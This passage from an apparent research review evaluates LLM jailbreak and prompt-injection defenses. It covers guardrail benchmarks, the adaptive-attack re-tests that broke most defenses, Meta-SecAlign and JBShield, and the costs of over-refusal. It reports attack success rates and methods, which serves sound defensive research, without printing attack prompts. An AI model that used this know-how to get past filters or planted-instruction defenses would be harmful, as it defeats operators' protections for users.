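Some disagreements are probably clerical errors. Zizzo and colleagues report identical results for Microsoft's Azure filter on both of their test sets, including 58.5% recall, but 26.4% recall on the two sets combined, which is impossible. For OpenAI's moderation filter, they report recall of 17% on one set, 7% on the other and 84.5% on both together. Swapping "flagged" and "passed" reproduces the 84.5% exactly. Neither mistake affects the small classifiers, but a reader who ranked commercial filters by the combined table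 would get the order badly wrong.

### Filters around a complete system

A guardrail's recall doesn't determine how often attacks succeed against the system it protects. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ten attacks on seven models with six filters, most of which could screen both the prompt and the reply. They used 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on matching topics, and concluded that at least one filter could detect nearly every attack.

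PromptGuard's results, from one of the six filters, are weak evidence for this conclusion. In a test without jailbreaks, it flagged every prompt, harmful or harmless, so it will "detect" any attack. OpenAI's o3 model, used as a filter, provides better evidence. It usually let less than 5% of attack attempts through, but it wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless prompts and took about seven seconds per sample.

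Llama Guard caught 96% of the plain harmful prompts with a false positive rate of 6%. When the same kinds of request were written as jailbreaks, between 0% and 48% got past both its input and output checks, depending on the attack and the model. So recall on plain requests is a poor guide to recall on disguised ones, even with the same topics and filter.

These pass rates include attempts that got past the filter but then failed against the model, so they don't measure how often attacks succeed against the whole system. For the attack PAIR on GPT-4o, 54% of attempts succeeded without a filter and 48% of all attempts got past Llama Guard. The share that did both could be from 2% to 48%. Xin and colleagues examined the successful attempts separately for only one model, Mistral 7B. They also ran the attacks as published, without tuning them to the filters. An attacker who tuned them would probably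 do better.

### Contamination, unfamiliar prompts and different policies

Test-set contamination means that test prompts, or close copies of them, were in the training data. Checking for it requires access to both the test prompts and the training data. In a typical audit, developers search the training data for exact copies of each test prompt, then for near copies, which they identify by measuring how many of the prompt's short word sequences also occur in a training text. They plant a few test prompts in the data to confirm that the search finds them. They then remove the matches from the test and recompute the score.

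A benchmark can overlap heavily with a model's training data without inflating the model's score much. Oblakov and colleagues found that 21.3% of the prompts in Aegis-2.0, a public safety benchmark, overlapped with their own model's training data, even though they had tried to remove such overlap beforehand. Dropping the 199 exact matches changed the F1 from 0.8229 to 0.8230, and applying a much stricter overlap filter lowered it only to 0.809.

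The audit compares texts only within one language, so it found almost no overlap for an English test set whose Russian original was partly in the training data. The remaining prompts may also resemble the training data in ways that a search for copies misses. Because the training data is private, nobody outside the company can repeat the audit.

A guardrail can also do badly on new prompts without having memorized anything. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using 18 collections of prompts. The AUC for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.996 in the usual kind of test, where training and test prompts come from the same collections, but 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole collection at a time. The test prompts were new to the classifier in both cases, but only in the first had it trained on other prompts from the same source.

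The likely reason is that the classifiers learned to recognise which collection a text came from. Six of the collections contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text, such as office emails, so a classifier could do well by recognising the source. A second classifier, trained to identify the collection, was right 96.6% of the time. Pooling the scores of separately trained classifiers may explain part of the fall in AUC, because their scales can differ. But accuracy also fell by 1 to 25 points on the six collections with an official test set, and several standard remedies failed to close the gap.

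Oblakov and colleagues had a similar problem with a test set they had reserved until their model was finished. The guardrail flagged 56% of the harmless replies in it, compared with 4% and 19% on two of the sets they had used during development. The new replies were mostly role-play, which may have looked suspicious even when harmless.

The third possibility is that the guardrail and the benchmark disagree about what counts as harmful. Oblakov and colleagues describe their categories as one deployment policy rather than a general definition of harm. On one set of Russian replies, the median guardrail in their comparison flagged 90.5% of the replies labelled harmless. When most guardrails disagree with a label, the label is at least as suspect as the guardrails. One of Young's examples of a new attack is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many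 companies would want their chatbot to answer.

Policy may also explain part of LlamaGuard-3-8B's poor result in Young's test, where most of the harmful public prompts were jailbreak templates collected from the web. A template with instructions for a chatbot to ignore its rules may not contain a dangerous request, so a guardrail designed to detect dangerous subjects can reasonably classify it as safe. Oblakov and colleagues measured 99% recall for the same model on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly harmful requests. A badly matched input format could also have contributed to the poor result in Young's test.

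For Qwen3Guard, unfamiliar framing is a better-supported explanation than memorization. The new prompts differed from the public ones in both style and age, and Young concedes that the test can't prove contamination. Age alone also predicts the results poorly. The ten guardrails misclassified more than half of the web templates from 2022 and 2023, but only 9% to 28% of the newer JailbreakBench requests.

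A fairer test for memorization would use new prompts written in the style of the old benchmark, with the same mix of harmful and harmless requests and the same labelling rules. If recall fell on those prompts, contamination would be the most likely cause. If it fell only on a second new set with business or research framing, the guardrail would need more varied training data, and removing copied prompts from the benchmark wouldn't help.

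## Do defenses hold against attackers who adapt to them?

The guardrails in Young's test missed most of the new prompts, although nobody had tuned those prompts to any one guardrail. An attacker who can query a defense and revise the prompt after each failure should succeed more often, and a claim that a defense is secure has to include that attacker.

Such a claim makes sense only together with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can do and can spend. If A is the set of attacks that the threat model allows, the number that matters for a defense D is

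worst-case ASR(D) = the maximum of ASR(a, D) over all attacks a in A

A fixed test set covers only a few attacks, usually ones older than the defense, so it gives only a lower bound on the highest success rate attackers could achieve. Adding more old prompts does little to bring the measured rate closer to that maximum. Attackers have every reason to send whatever the test left out, whereas ordinary software can be tested on typical inputs because its future users will mostly resemble its current ones.

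Whether a defense appears to hold can depend on the threat model used to test it. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) studied defenses meant to stop rivals from copying a model by training on its outputs. The researchers varied the number of queries and one feature of the interface, and found that a test at one setting provides very little evidence of robustness at others.

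### What happened with image classifiers

Many published defenses for image classifiers failed once attackers adapted to them. These defenses are meant to stop small changes to an image's pixels, often invisible to people, from making a classifier mislabel it. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses from a leading machine learning conference. Seven made the standard attacks fail by hiding the gradients those attacks follow, but images that fooled the classifier still existed. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Two years later Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defenses, even though the developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. Most of the thirteen did not help even partially.

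The field then got a standard test, AutoAttack, released in 2020. It combines several attacks that need no tuning, so a researcher can't weaken them by choosing bad settings. A public leaderboard, RobustBench, uses it to rank defenses. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) credits such standard attacks with largely solving the evaluation problem for image classifiers and finds no equivalent for jailbreaks.

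An equivalent for jailbreaks would be harder to build. In the image tests, an attack succeeds if it causes a wrong label within a fixed limit on pixel changes, and a gradient search that needs little compute works well. A jailbreak can be any text, a judge has to decide whether it worked, and skilled people still often beat the automatic attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) standardizes the procedure from experimental design to grading, so that differences in score come from the systems and not the testing. That would make results more comparable, but the scores can still all be too low if the attacks are weak.

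### Twelve defenses tested again

In October 2025, 14 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, including Carlini and Tramèr, published *The Attacker Moves Second*, a re-test of 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They chose the defenses to cover four techniques: protective prompts, training on attacks, separate detectors, and checks that rely on information the attacker supposedly lacks. The 12 are not a random sample, and they exclude systems such as CaMeL, in which the model plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because the attacks would have been bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. The researchers say such systems suit only a limited set of tasks.

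The team assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how hard it was to break. The attacker's access ranged from seeing the model's internals to seeing only its outputs. The automatic attacker also saw each detector's confidence score. For each defense, the team picked the kind of attack they expected to work best, and they checked the successful attacks by hand.

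The table covers the eight defenses tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools such as email on a user's behalf and some of the data it reads contains planted instructions. The static attack comes with AgentDojo. The adaptive attack is an automatic search that makes up to 800 queries for each of 80 tasks. The first two columns of results are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for Meta-SecAlign, which is a trained version of Llama 3.3 70B.

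| Defense | Static attack | Adaptive attack | Adaptive attack on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2% reported, 5% re-measured | 96% | – |

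The other four defenses did no better. The attack success rate reached 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. RPO had held the success rates of earlier off-the-shelf attacks on Vicuna 13B to between 0% and 60%. The attacks on StruQ and Data Sentinel succeeded in every case tested, although Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost nothing. The original papers for most of the 12 defenses reported attack success rates near zero.

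#### The less extreme results

PIGuard held the ASR to between 49% and 71%, depending on the model, but it also blocked a good deal of legitimate work. GPT-5 Mini was the hardest model to attack, and the static attack never succeeded against it, with or without a defense. Anyone who tested a new defense on GPT-5 Mini with that attack would therefore have reported an ASR of 0%, whether or not the defense worked.

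Under the adaptive attack, Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. The paper states that protective prompts add no robustness, which fits the results for the other models but not for GPT-5 Mini. Part of the drop may be due to chance, because the search ran only once per task and its results vary a lot between runs. The researchers believe a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test this.

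#### The contest

The team also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On each of the 29 scenarios where people and the automatic search can be compared, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded 69% of the time. However, this compares hundreds of people with one run of a program. Of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios, one succeeded 75% of the time and the other two did worse than the search.

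The contest's results look quite different when measured by the share of submissions that succeeded. Against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4% of submissions succeeded with MELON in place and 11.1% without it. On another model, the success rate was higher with PromptGuard (23.8%) than without it (9.3%). A detector is unlikely to help attackers that much, so the contestants on the two challenges probably differed in skill or practice. A few pairings of model and defense show a rate of 0.0%, even though the paper reports that contestants beat every challenge. Rounding could explain this, as could the contest's stricter rule that the model also had to finish the user's own task.

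The researchers warn that their numbers can't be used to rank the defenses. They followed each original paper's benchmark where they could and used different attacks on different defenses, so 98% for RPO and 71% for PIGuard can't be compared directly. Other work supports the general finding. Zhan and colleagues had earlier re-tested eight defenses against prompt injection, and adaptive attacks got past each one more than half the time, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026).

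### JBShield and its replacement

JBShield is a detector that reads a model's activations. It looks for two signals, one for harmful content and one for a jailbreak, and raises the alarm only when both are strong. Its developers did test it against adaptive attacks. *JBShield* (2025) reports three of them on five models, with 50 prompts per model. All three had an ASR of 0% on Llama 3 8B. The worst results were 18% on Vicuna 7B and 14% on Mistral 7B. (The text gives the average for one attack as 0.4%, but the five figures in the table average 3.6%.)

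In *Revisiting JBShield* (May 2026), Derya and Sunar tested JBShield again on Llama 3 8B, giving the attacker full knowledge of the model and the defense, including the detector's thresholds. The standard GCG attack didn't evade JBShield. Their first tailored attack had a success rate of 1% to 6%, and their second ranged from 0% to 50% depending on its settings. The third averaged 46.2% over five setups against the detector and reached 30.7% against the full system, which also steers the model's activations back towards refusal. Adjusting the detector with different amounts of data didn't fix the problem.

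These rates exclude the 4 to 12 of every 100 requests for which the attack produced no candidate prompt. Counting those as failures lowers the 46.2% to about 43% and the 30.7% to 27%, which makes little difference to the conclusion. The earlier attempts are more troubling, because if Derya and Sunar had stopped after the first one, they could have truthfully reported that JBShield withstood an adaptive attack, with an attack success rate of at most 6%.

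They also propose a replacement detector that compares the model's activations at several layers with the usual pattern. The stronger of their two adaptive attacks on it had an ASR of 7% and needed 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. This 7% is the same kind of evidence as JBShield's original 0%, because it comes from the designers' attack on their own defense, on one model. The new detector also missed 42% of prompts from PAIR and 28% from AutoDAN, two attacks that are years older and don't target it. A missed prompt isn't always a successful jailbreak, but an attacker might well do better with PAIR than with the tailored attack.

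### One defense, several adaptive attacks

Readers can therefore tell little from the word "adaptive" alone about how hard an attacker tried, and the tests of Meta-SecAlign show how widely that effort can vary. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained models to ignore instructions planted in untrusted data, then tested them with static attacks and with GCG. *PISmith* (2026) compared several attacks on the 8-billion-parameter version, including one that trains a separate model to write injections.

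| Attack | Model size | Tested by | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, AgentDojo | 70B | Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues | 1.9% |
| GCG, AlpacaFarm | 70B | Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues | 47.1% |
| Search, AgentDojo | 70B | *The Attacker Moves Second* | 96% |
| Three search attacks, average of 13 benchmarks | 8B | *PISmith* | 11%, 16% and 21% |
| Trained attacker, average of 13 benchmarks | 8B | *PISmith* | 87% |

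Some rows use different benchmarks, so the differences between them don't come from the attacks alone. But the last two rows use the same model and benchmarks, and there the trained attacker got through Meta-SecAlign 87% of the time on a single attempt. A careful group that ran only the three search attacks could have concluded that Meta-SecAlign stops about four attacks in five, even though all three adjust to the defense's responses.

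### Defenses that kept low success rates

Some defenses hold up much better than others against adaptive attacks. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) attacked seven defenses on three models, using 50 AdvBench requests and full knowledge of each system. Four of the defenses always treat the same input the same way, and with these the model refused only 0% to 2% of the requests. The other three, including SmoothLLM, first change the input at random, for example by masking or replacing some of the words. With these, the model still refused 62% to 88% of the requests.

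Chen, Wei and colleagues got favorable results for randomized defenses but doubt them. They allowed attacks to add 20 tokens to the request, which they consider enough to make a harmful request look harmless to a detector, so they expect the true robustness to be low. A search that improves a prompt step by step depends on measuring whether each change helped. If the defense scrambles the prompt differently every time, a useful change can look useless, and the search fails even though some prompts would succeed. Seven of the nine image defenses in the 2018 study had looked stronger to their developers than they were for a similar reason.

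Their other tests show that a weak attack can easily make a defense look strong. Their attack had an ASR of 88% against one of the defenses without randomness. The ASR fell to 9% when the software split the text into tokens slightly differently in the final test than in the search.

For randomized defenses there is a second approach, which is to prove a limit that no attack can beat. Let f(z) be a detector's score for a text z, and let the defense replace the input x with a random variant z. The defense's average score is

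g(x) = E[f(z)], with z drawn from p(z | x)

The defense is certified for up to d changed tokens if g stays above the detection threshold for every text that differs from x in at most d tokens. The guarantee covers all attacks of that size, including ones nobody has invented yet. For a detector based on GPT-4o, the proof covered 2.02 changed tokens on average. For one based on Llama 3 8B, where the attacker could only change tokens in a limited region, it covered 6.41. The attacks in the experiments used 20 tokens, well beyond both limits. The measured 62% to 88% is therefore an upper bound on how robust these defenses are against the attacks that matter, and nobody knows how much lower the true figure is.

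Ordinary program code gives firmer protection where a rule can express what must not happen. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine setups in which a model had to keep secrets from an attacker program that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. A filter in the application's code that checked each reply before sending it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) independently re-tested Progent, which restricts what an agent is allowed to do. In a small preliminary test, the attack succeeded 4.2% of the time before it adapted to the defense and 2.6% after.

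Both results concern secrets or actions, which a program can check with fixed rules. The results don't carry over easily to jailbreaks, where the harm is in the meaning of the text and a judge, usually another model, has to assess it.

### Did the original results fail to reproduce?

For Meta-SecAlign, the jump from 2% to 96% mostly reflects a change of attack, not a failure to reproduce the original result. *The Attacker Moves Second* also ran a static attack against it and measured 5%, or 4 of 80 tasks, which is close enough to the reported 2% for chance to explain the difference. Derya and Sunar also found that standard GCG still fails against JBShield. The original measurements seem about right for the attacks they covered, but the conclusion that other attacks would fail too doesn't hold. The same was true of RepNoise and TAR, the defenses against fine-tuning that Qi and colleagues re-tested.

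Other cases are closer to a real failure to reproduce. The JBShield paper doesn't fully describe the adaptive attacks behind its 0% figure, and Derya and Sunar found no public code for them, so nobody else can check the figure even for those attacks. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the success rate of the static attack only from 30% to 28%, so it hardly helped there even against an attacker who didn't adapt.

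The re-tests aren't easy to rerun either. For some defenses, *The Attacker Moves Second* trained its attacker from a closed-source model without safety training, which most researchers can't obtain. Its search used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model. Still, a successful attack is much easier to confirm than a successful defense, because someone who has the attack prompts and the same defended model only needs to send the prompts again. To trust a failed attack as evidence that a defense works, other researchers need to know how strong the attack was, how long it ran and whether it contained a bug.

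### What the defenders say

In the revised version of their paper, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues concede that Meta-SecAlign is still vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks, and they present it as an initial step. They also report that it lowered the attack success rate from 98.1% to 47.1% in their own GCG test on the 70B model, with little loss of ordinary ability.

In another reply, *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* says that the attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* need "unrealistic amounts of compute". (It presents a more efficient attack, so the claim favors its own work.) The description is fair for training a new attacker against each defense, but less so for the search attack. When the search attack succeeded, it took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defense, and it usually stopped improving after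 100 to 200. A determined amateur with an account could send that many, unless the provider noticed and closed the account.

The objection that these tests give attackers unrealistic access is stronger. Few outsiders would know the thresholds of a commercial system's detector or see its confidence score after every attempt, as these attackers did. Chen, Wei and colleagues say their results don't make the defenses useless in practice, because real attackers usually know less. But the search still succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without any knowledge of how it worked, compared with 95% with full knowledge. And when the model and the detector are both open, as with JBShield on Llama, full access is the realistic assumption.

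The best argument for imperfect defenses is that they make attacks more expensive. *SecPO* (2026), by a team that overlaps with Meta-SecAlign's, measured this in dollars. The researchers ran an adaptive search with up to 800 tries on each of 80 AgentDojo examples, against three versions of Qwen3.6-27B. The last column below is a rough estimate that adds the cost of failed searches, assuming each one used all 800 tries at the same price per query.

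| Version | ASR | Mean cost of a successful attack | Estimated cost per success, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 81.3% | $0.88 | $7 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 78.8% | $5.92 | $18 |
| SecPO | 8.8% | $34.90 | $1,300 |

Meta-SecAlign barely changes the attack success rate here, but it makes a successful attack nearly seven times as expensive. Whether that matters depends on how much the attacker stands to gain. A six-dollar cost won't protect a company's email, but it could make mass attacks on random users unprofitable. SecPO raises the cost much further, though its designers again measured this themselves, and their mean is based on only seven successful attacks.

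If the aim of a defense is to make attacks take more effort, papers should report the ASR at several query budgets. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) does this for current models. The most robust of them, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the largest budget tested. A paper that stopped at 150 queries would have reported an ASR of 13%, compared with 34% at the largest budget.

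*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared static and adaptive attacks on only 40 vulnerable cases per model, because running every adaptive attack on all the cases would have been too expensive. Even if no attack succeeded on those 40, the true attack success rate on such cases could be as high as 9%.

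## Can the reported costs to usefulness be compared?

A defense that makes attacks harder also has drawbacks for the people who run and use the model. If a guardrail stops 95% of attacks but blocks one harmless request in five, most companies will switch it off. Papers on defenses usually report some drawback of this kind, but they measure different drawbacks on different prompts, so a defense can seem to have none in one paper and serious ones in another.

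### What a defense costs

The loss of usefulness that users notice first is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. XSTest measures it with 250 harmless questions that contain alarming words, and OR-Bench with 80,000 harmless prompts that look toxic. Ordinary requests, such as the 805 instructions in the AlpacaEval benchmark, trigger far fewer refusals. In a guardrail survey that includes its own benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that one version of the guardrail SelfDefend flagged 22.1% of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts, while no guardrail flagged more than 8.3% of the AlpacaEval instructions. A company's customers would probably see a different rate from either of these, because it would depend on how often they ask borderline questions.

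A defense can also make answers worse without refusing anything, for example by rewriting the question. AlpacaEval's main purpose is to compare the quality of answers. A language model compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model, and the share of comparisons that the tested model wins is its win rate. Such judges tend to prefer longer answers, so the newer version of the benchmark estimates what the win rate would be if length made no difference. *CASCADE* uses this version and reports the relative change, averaged over several models:

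change in utility = (win rate with defense − win rate without) / win rate without

A fall from 50% to 45% is a loss of 10% relative to the starting score but 5 percentage points by subtraction, and papers don't always make clear which one they report.

Capability tests are the easiest for a defense to pass. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark called Security Cube, which tests usefulness with mathematics and logic problems. Most defenses did little or no harm to performance on these problems. This is to be expected whatever the over-refusal rate, because such problems contain nothing that would trigger a filter. A guardrail that blocked every question about medicines, knives or computer viruses could still get a perfect score.

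The remaining costs are delay, memory and money. Researchers usually measure delay as

extra delay = response time with the defense − response time without it

The measured delay depends on which prompts a paper times. A guardrail that screens prompts saves the model from answering the ones it blocks, and Wang and colleagues found that some guardrails shortened the total response time on attack prompts. A guardrail that screens replies has to wait until the model has finished. Some papers count extra tokens instead, which is only a rough guide to monetary cost, because a token that a small classifier reads costs much less than one that a large model writes.

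### Comparing guardrails at the same false positive rate

A guardrail's results depend on where the operator sets its threshold. Suppose researchers try guardrails A and B at three thresholds each (the numbers are invented):

| Harmless prompts blocked | Attacks caught by A | Attacks caught by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 55% |
| 5% | 82% | 84% |
| 10% | 86% | 96% |

If guardrail B's developers set it to block 10% of harmless prompts and run guardrail A at a default setting that blocks 1%, they can correctly report that B catches 96% of attacks and A only 75%. But when both are set to a false positive rate of 1%, A misses 25 of 100 attacks and B misses 45, so an operator who can't tolerate a higher rate should choose A, even though B is better at 10%. A single summary such as the AUC can hide this change in ranking because it includes thresholds that nobody would use.

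A fair comparison therefore fixes the false positive rate in advance, or plots the share of attacks caught against the share of harmless prompts blocked across all thresholds. It also needs many harmless prompts. A guardrail that flags none of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions could still have an actual false positive rate of almost 0.5%. At that rate, a service with a million harmless requests a day would block more than 4,000 of them. Some defenses, such as a protective system prompt, have no threshold to adjust. To compare one with a guardrail, a researcher can measure the protected model's refusal rate on harmless prompts and set the guardrail to the same rate.

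The guardrails Wang and colleagues tested had very different false positive rates on OR-Bench. SelfDefend's was 22.1%, while WildGuard's was over 10% when it screened prompts and under 5% when it screened replies. Some of the differences between the guardrails' attack success rates may therefore come from stricter settings rather than better detection.

### Five studies that tested many defenses

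When the developers of a defense test its rivals, they choose the settings for both, which can bias the comparison. The guardrail survey, Security Cube and three other studies avoid some of this bias by running many defenses in one setup. Of the five, *PANDAGUARD* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covered the most models, and *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covered the most defenses. Only *CASCADE* was designed to find good combinations of defenses.

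| Study | Attacks | Defenses | Protected models | Costs measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaGuard | 19 | 9 | 49 | AlpacaEval win rate, tokens |
| Wang and colleagues | 9 | 9 | 2 | False positives, delay, memory |
| TeleAI-Safety | 19 | 29 | 1 | None |
| Security Cube | 13 | 5 | 2 | Mathematics and logic, tokens, delay, memory |
| CASCADE | 19 | 15 | Varies by step | AlpacaEval win rate, memory |

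In Shen and colleagues' tests, the average ASR without a defense was 12%. Paraphrasing, in which a second model rewords the prompt before it reaches the main model, gave the best result, lowering the average to 4%. A version of SmoothLLM used up to five times as many tokens as the undefended model. Some defenses lowered the quality of answers by up to 25%, which is probably a relative loss because the win rates lie roughly between 30% and 50%. A filter that blocks prompts with improbable wording kept the answers good but left the average ASR at 12%.

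*TeleAI-Safety* lists measuring trade-offs between safety and utility among its contributions, but it reports only ASRs for its 29 defenses. Readers therefore can't tell whether the defenses with the lowest ASRs also block a large share of harmless requests.

*CASCADE* measures usefulness before security. It drops the defenses and combinations with the lowest win rates and runs attacks only against the rest. This saves computation and prevents a defense that refuses everything from winning. However, it might also drop a very secure defense that reduces usefulness moderately, so the recommendations suit operators who care most about the quality of ordinary answers.

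#### Cheap and expensive protection

Security Cube reports each defense's success as the relative fall in attack success rate (ASR), so a drop from 40% to 10% counts as 75%. The table averages Security Cube's published results over the 13 attacks. SelfReminder adds safety instructions to the system prompt, Hidden State Guard reads the model's activations, and Aligner has a second model rewrite the reply.

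| Defense | Fall in ASR, Mistral 7B | Fall in ASR, Llama 3 8B | Extra tokens | Extra memory | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 71% | 77% | 0 | 0 | 0.2 s |
| SelfReminder | 31% | 91% | 87 | 0 | 1.4 s |
| Llama Guard | 69% | 58% | 636 | 15.3 GB | 0.8 s |
| Hidden State Guard | 88% | 92% | 298 | 5.9 GB | 3.2 s |
| Aligner | 45% | 39% | 2,279 | 5.9 GB | 29.7 s |

On Llama 3, SelfReminder, which adds a few sentences of safety instructions, did almost as well as the activation detector and used no extra memory. On Mistral it did much worse, and it had no effect against two of the attacks. Security Cube suggests that Mistral's safety training is too weak for the reminder to reinforce. Aligner had by far the highest overhead and, on Llama, was the least effective defense. Higher overhead therefore doesn't guarantee better protection, but a paper that tested SelfReminder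 only on Llama would have made it look like an effective, low-overhead defense for any model.

None of these costs includes over-refusal, and Circuit Breakers' zeros leave out the cost of training the model in the first place.

#### One score for everything

Wang and colleagues combined five measures into one score: the ASR, the delay, the memory, the false positive rate on OR-Bench and the share of attacks that get past the guardrail. They rescaled each measure so that the best guardrail got 1 and the worst got 0, then averaged the five with equal weight. PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta, came first of 13 configurations. GuardReasoner, which generates step-by-step reasoning before its verdict, came last, although it had the lowest ASR when it screened prompts (13.5%, compared with 23.7% without a defense).

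The ranking depends heavily on how the measures are weighted. If we leave out delay and memory and weight the other three measures equally, the version of GuardReasoner that screens replies rises from near the bottom to first place, and PromptGuard falls from first to seventh. An operator with plenty of computing power would prefer this second ranking. PromptGuard's original first place is also hard to reconcile with the fact that it let through at least 94% of the prompts from five of the nine attacks.

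Rescaling also makes each score depend on the best and worst guardrails in the test, so adding one very slow guardrail would make all the others look fast. It is safer to ask which guardrails are worse than some other guardrail on every measure. By the published scores, only GradSafe is, since it scores worse than PromptGuard on all five. Choosing among the other 12 requires a judgment about which measures matter most, and an average obscures whose judgment it reflects.

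### Where the rankings agree and where they don't

All the studies that measured costs found that no defense was best at everything. They also found that filters that look for improbable wording work well against GCG's strange suffixes but poorly against most other attacks. Such a filter cut GCG's ASR from 89% to 3% on Vicuna 13B in Wang and colleagues' tests, and from 58% to 3% on Vicuna 7B in *TeleAI-Safety*. GuardReasoner also did well in both studies.

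Beyond that, the agreement is poor. PandaGuard and TeleAI-Safety share at least seven defenses. The table gives the average ASR over each study's attacks.

| Defense | PandaGuard, 49 models | TeleAI-Safety, Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 51% |
| Paraphrasing | 4% | 27% |
| Instruction to put safety first | 6% | 24% |
| SelfReminder | 6% | 23% |
| SmoothLLM | 9% | 23% |
| Examples of refusals in the prompt | 10% | 15% |
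| RPO | 11% | 26% |
| Filter for improbable wording | 12% | 27% |

Paraphrasing comes first in one study and ties for last in the other. Adding examples of refusals is one of the weaker defenses in PandaGuard, but in TeleAI-Safety it is the best of these seven and second among all 29. The rankings in the two columns are almost uncorrelated.

The choice of models may explain some of this, since Vicuna 7B is old and has little safety training. Paraphrasing also depends on the model that does the rewording, which in PandaGuard was Llama 3.1 8B. If that model softens a harmful request, the main model may answer a harmless question. This explanation fits PandaGuard's results with a keyword judge, where paraphrasing raised the average ASR from 45% to 68%, presumably because the replies contained neither a refusal nor the harmful content. Paraphrasing is therefore the best or nearly the worst of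 the nine defenses, depending on the judge. These results might also mean that paraphrasing changes what users asked for, a loss of usefulness that a win rate on innocuous instructions would mostly not show.

Judges disagree at least as much in *TeleAI-Safety*. Its 19 judges put PAIR's success rate against undefended Vicuna 7B anywhere from 2% to 98%.

Results for Llama Guard conflict in a similar way, even when it protects the same model, Llama 3 8B. It lowered the ASR by about 5% on average when Wang and colleagues used it to screen prompts, and by 58% in Security Cube. For DrAttack and MultiJail, two attacks that both studies used, Wang and colleagues found no effect, while Security Cube found reductions of 67% and 72%. The studies may have used different versions of Llama Guard. Wang and colleagues used the original, which has 7 billion parameters, while Security Cube describes its version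 as larger than a 7-billion-parameter model.

#### Results worse than the original papers

SmoothLLM is the clearest case of a defense that did worse when other researchers tested it. The first version of its paper claimed that it reduced GCG's ASR to below 1% on several models. Wang and colleagues measured 14% on Vicuna 13B, down from 89% without the defense. They altered 10% of the characters in each prompt, and a different setting might have done better. Even so, SmoothLLM clearly helps against GCG, the attack it was built for.

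Averaged over all nine attacks on Llama 3, the attack success rate was 30.3% with SmoothLLM and 23.7% without any defense. A single attack accounts for the whole difference. ActorAttack, which spreads a request over several turns of conversation, succeeded 89% of the time with SmoothLLM and 23% of the time without a defense. Excluding that attack, the averages are 23.0% with SmoothLLM and 23.8% without. SmoothLLM may make the model more vulnerable to such conversations, but the increase could also come from the way the test program passed a conversation through a defense designed for single prompts. Someone should check the transcripts before repeating the claim that SmoothLLM is worse than no defense.

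Another result in the same survey suggests how large such side effects can be. TAP, an attack that revises its prompts as it goes, succeeded 53% of the time against undefended Vicuna 13B and 83% of the time with the filter for improbable wording switched on. The filter let all of TAP's prompts through, so the increase must have come from something else, perhaps only luck in TAP's search. Differences of 20 or 30 points between guardrails under this attack may therefore mean little.

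JBShield's developers measured attack success rates of at most 18% on Vicuna 7B, even with adaptive attacks. In *TeleAI-Safety*, AutoDAN succeeded 33% of the time on the same model, PAIR 47% and a random search 61%, although none of these attacks had been tuned to JBShield. The two papers used different requests and may have judged success differently, but the gap fits what Derya and Sunar found on Llama 3.

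### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The most detailed claim by a company about how much a guardrail reduces a model's usefulness comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, in which one classifier screens prompts and another screens the reply as the model writes it. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples that language models wrote from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The main aim was to block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons.

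In a test with 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. In a sample of 5,000 conversations from real user traffic, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals, which was not statistically significant. The computing power needed to run the model rose by 23.7%.

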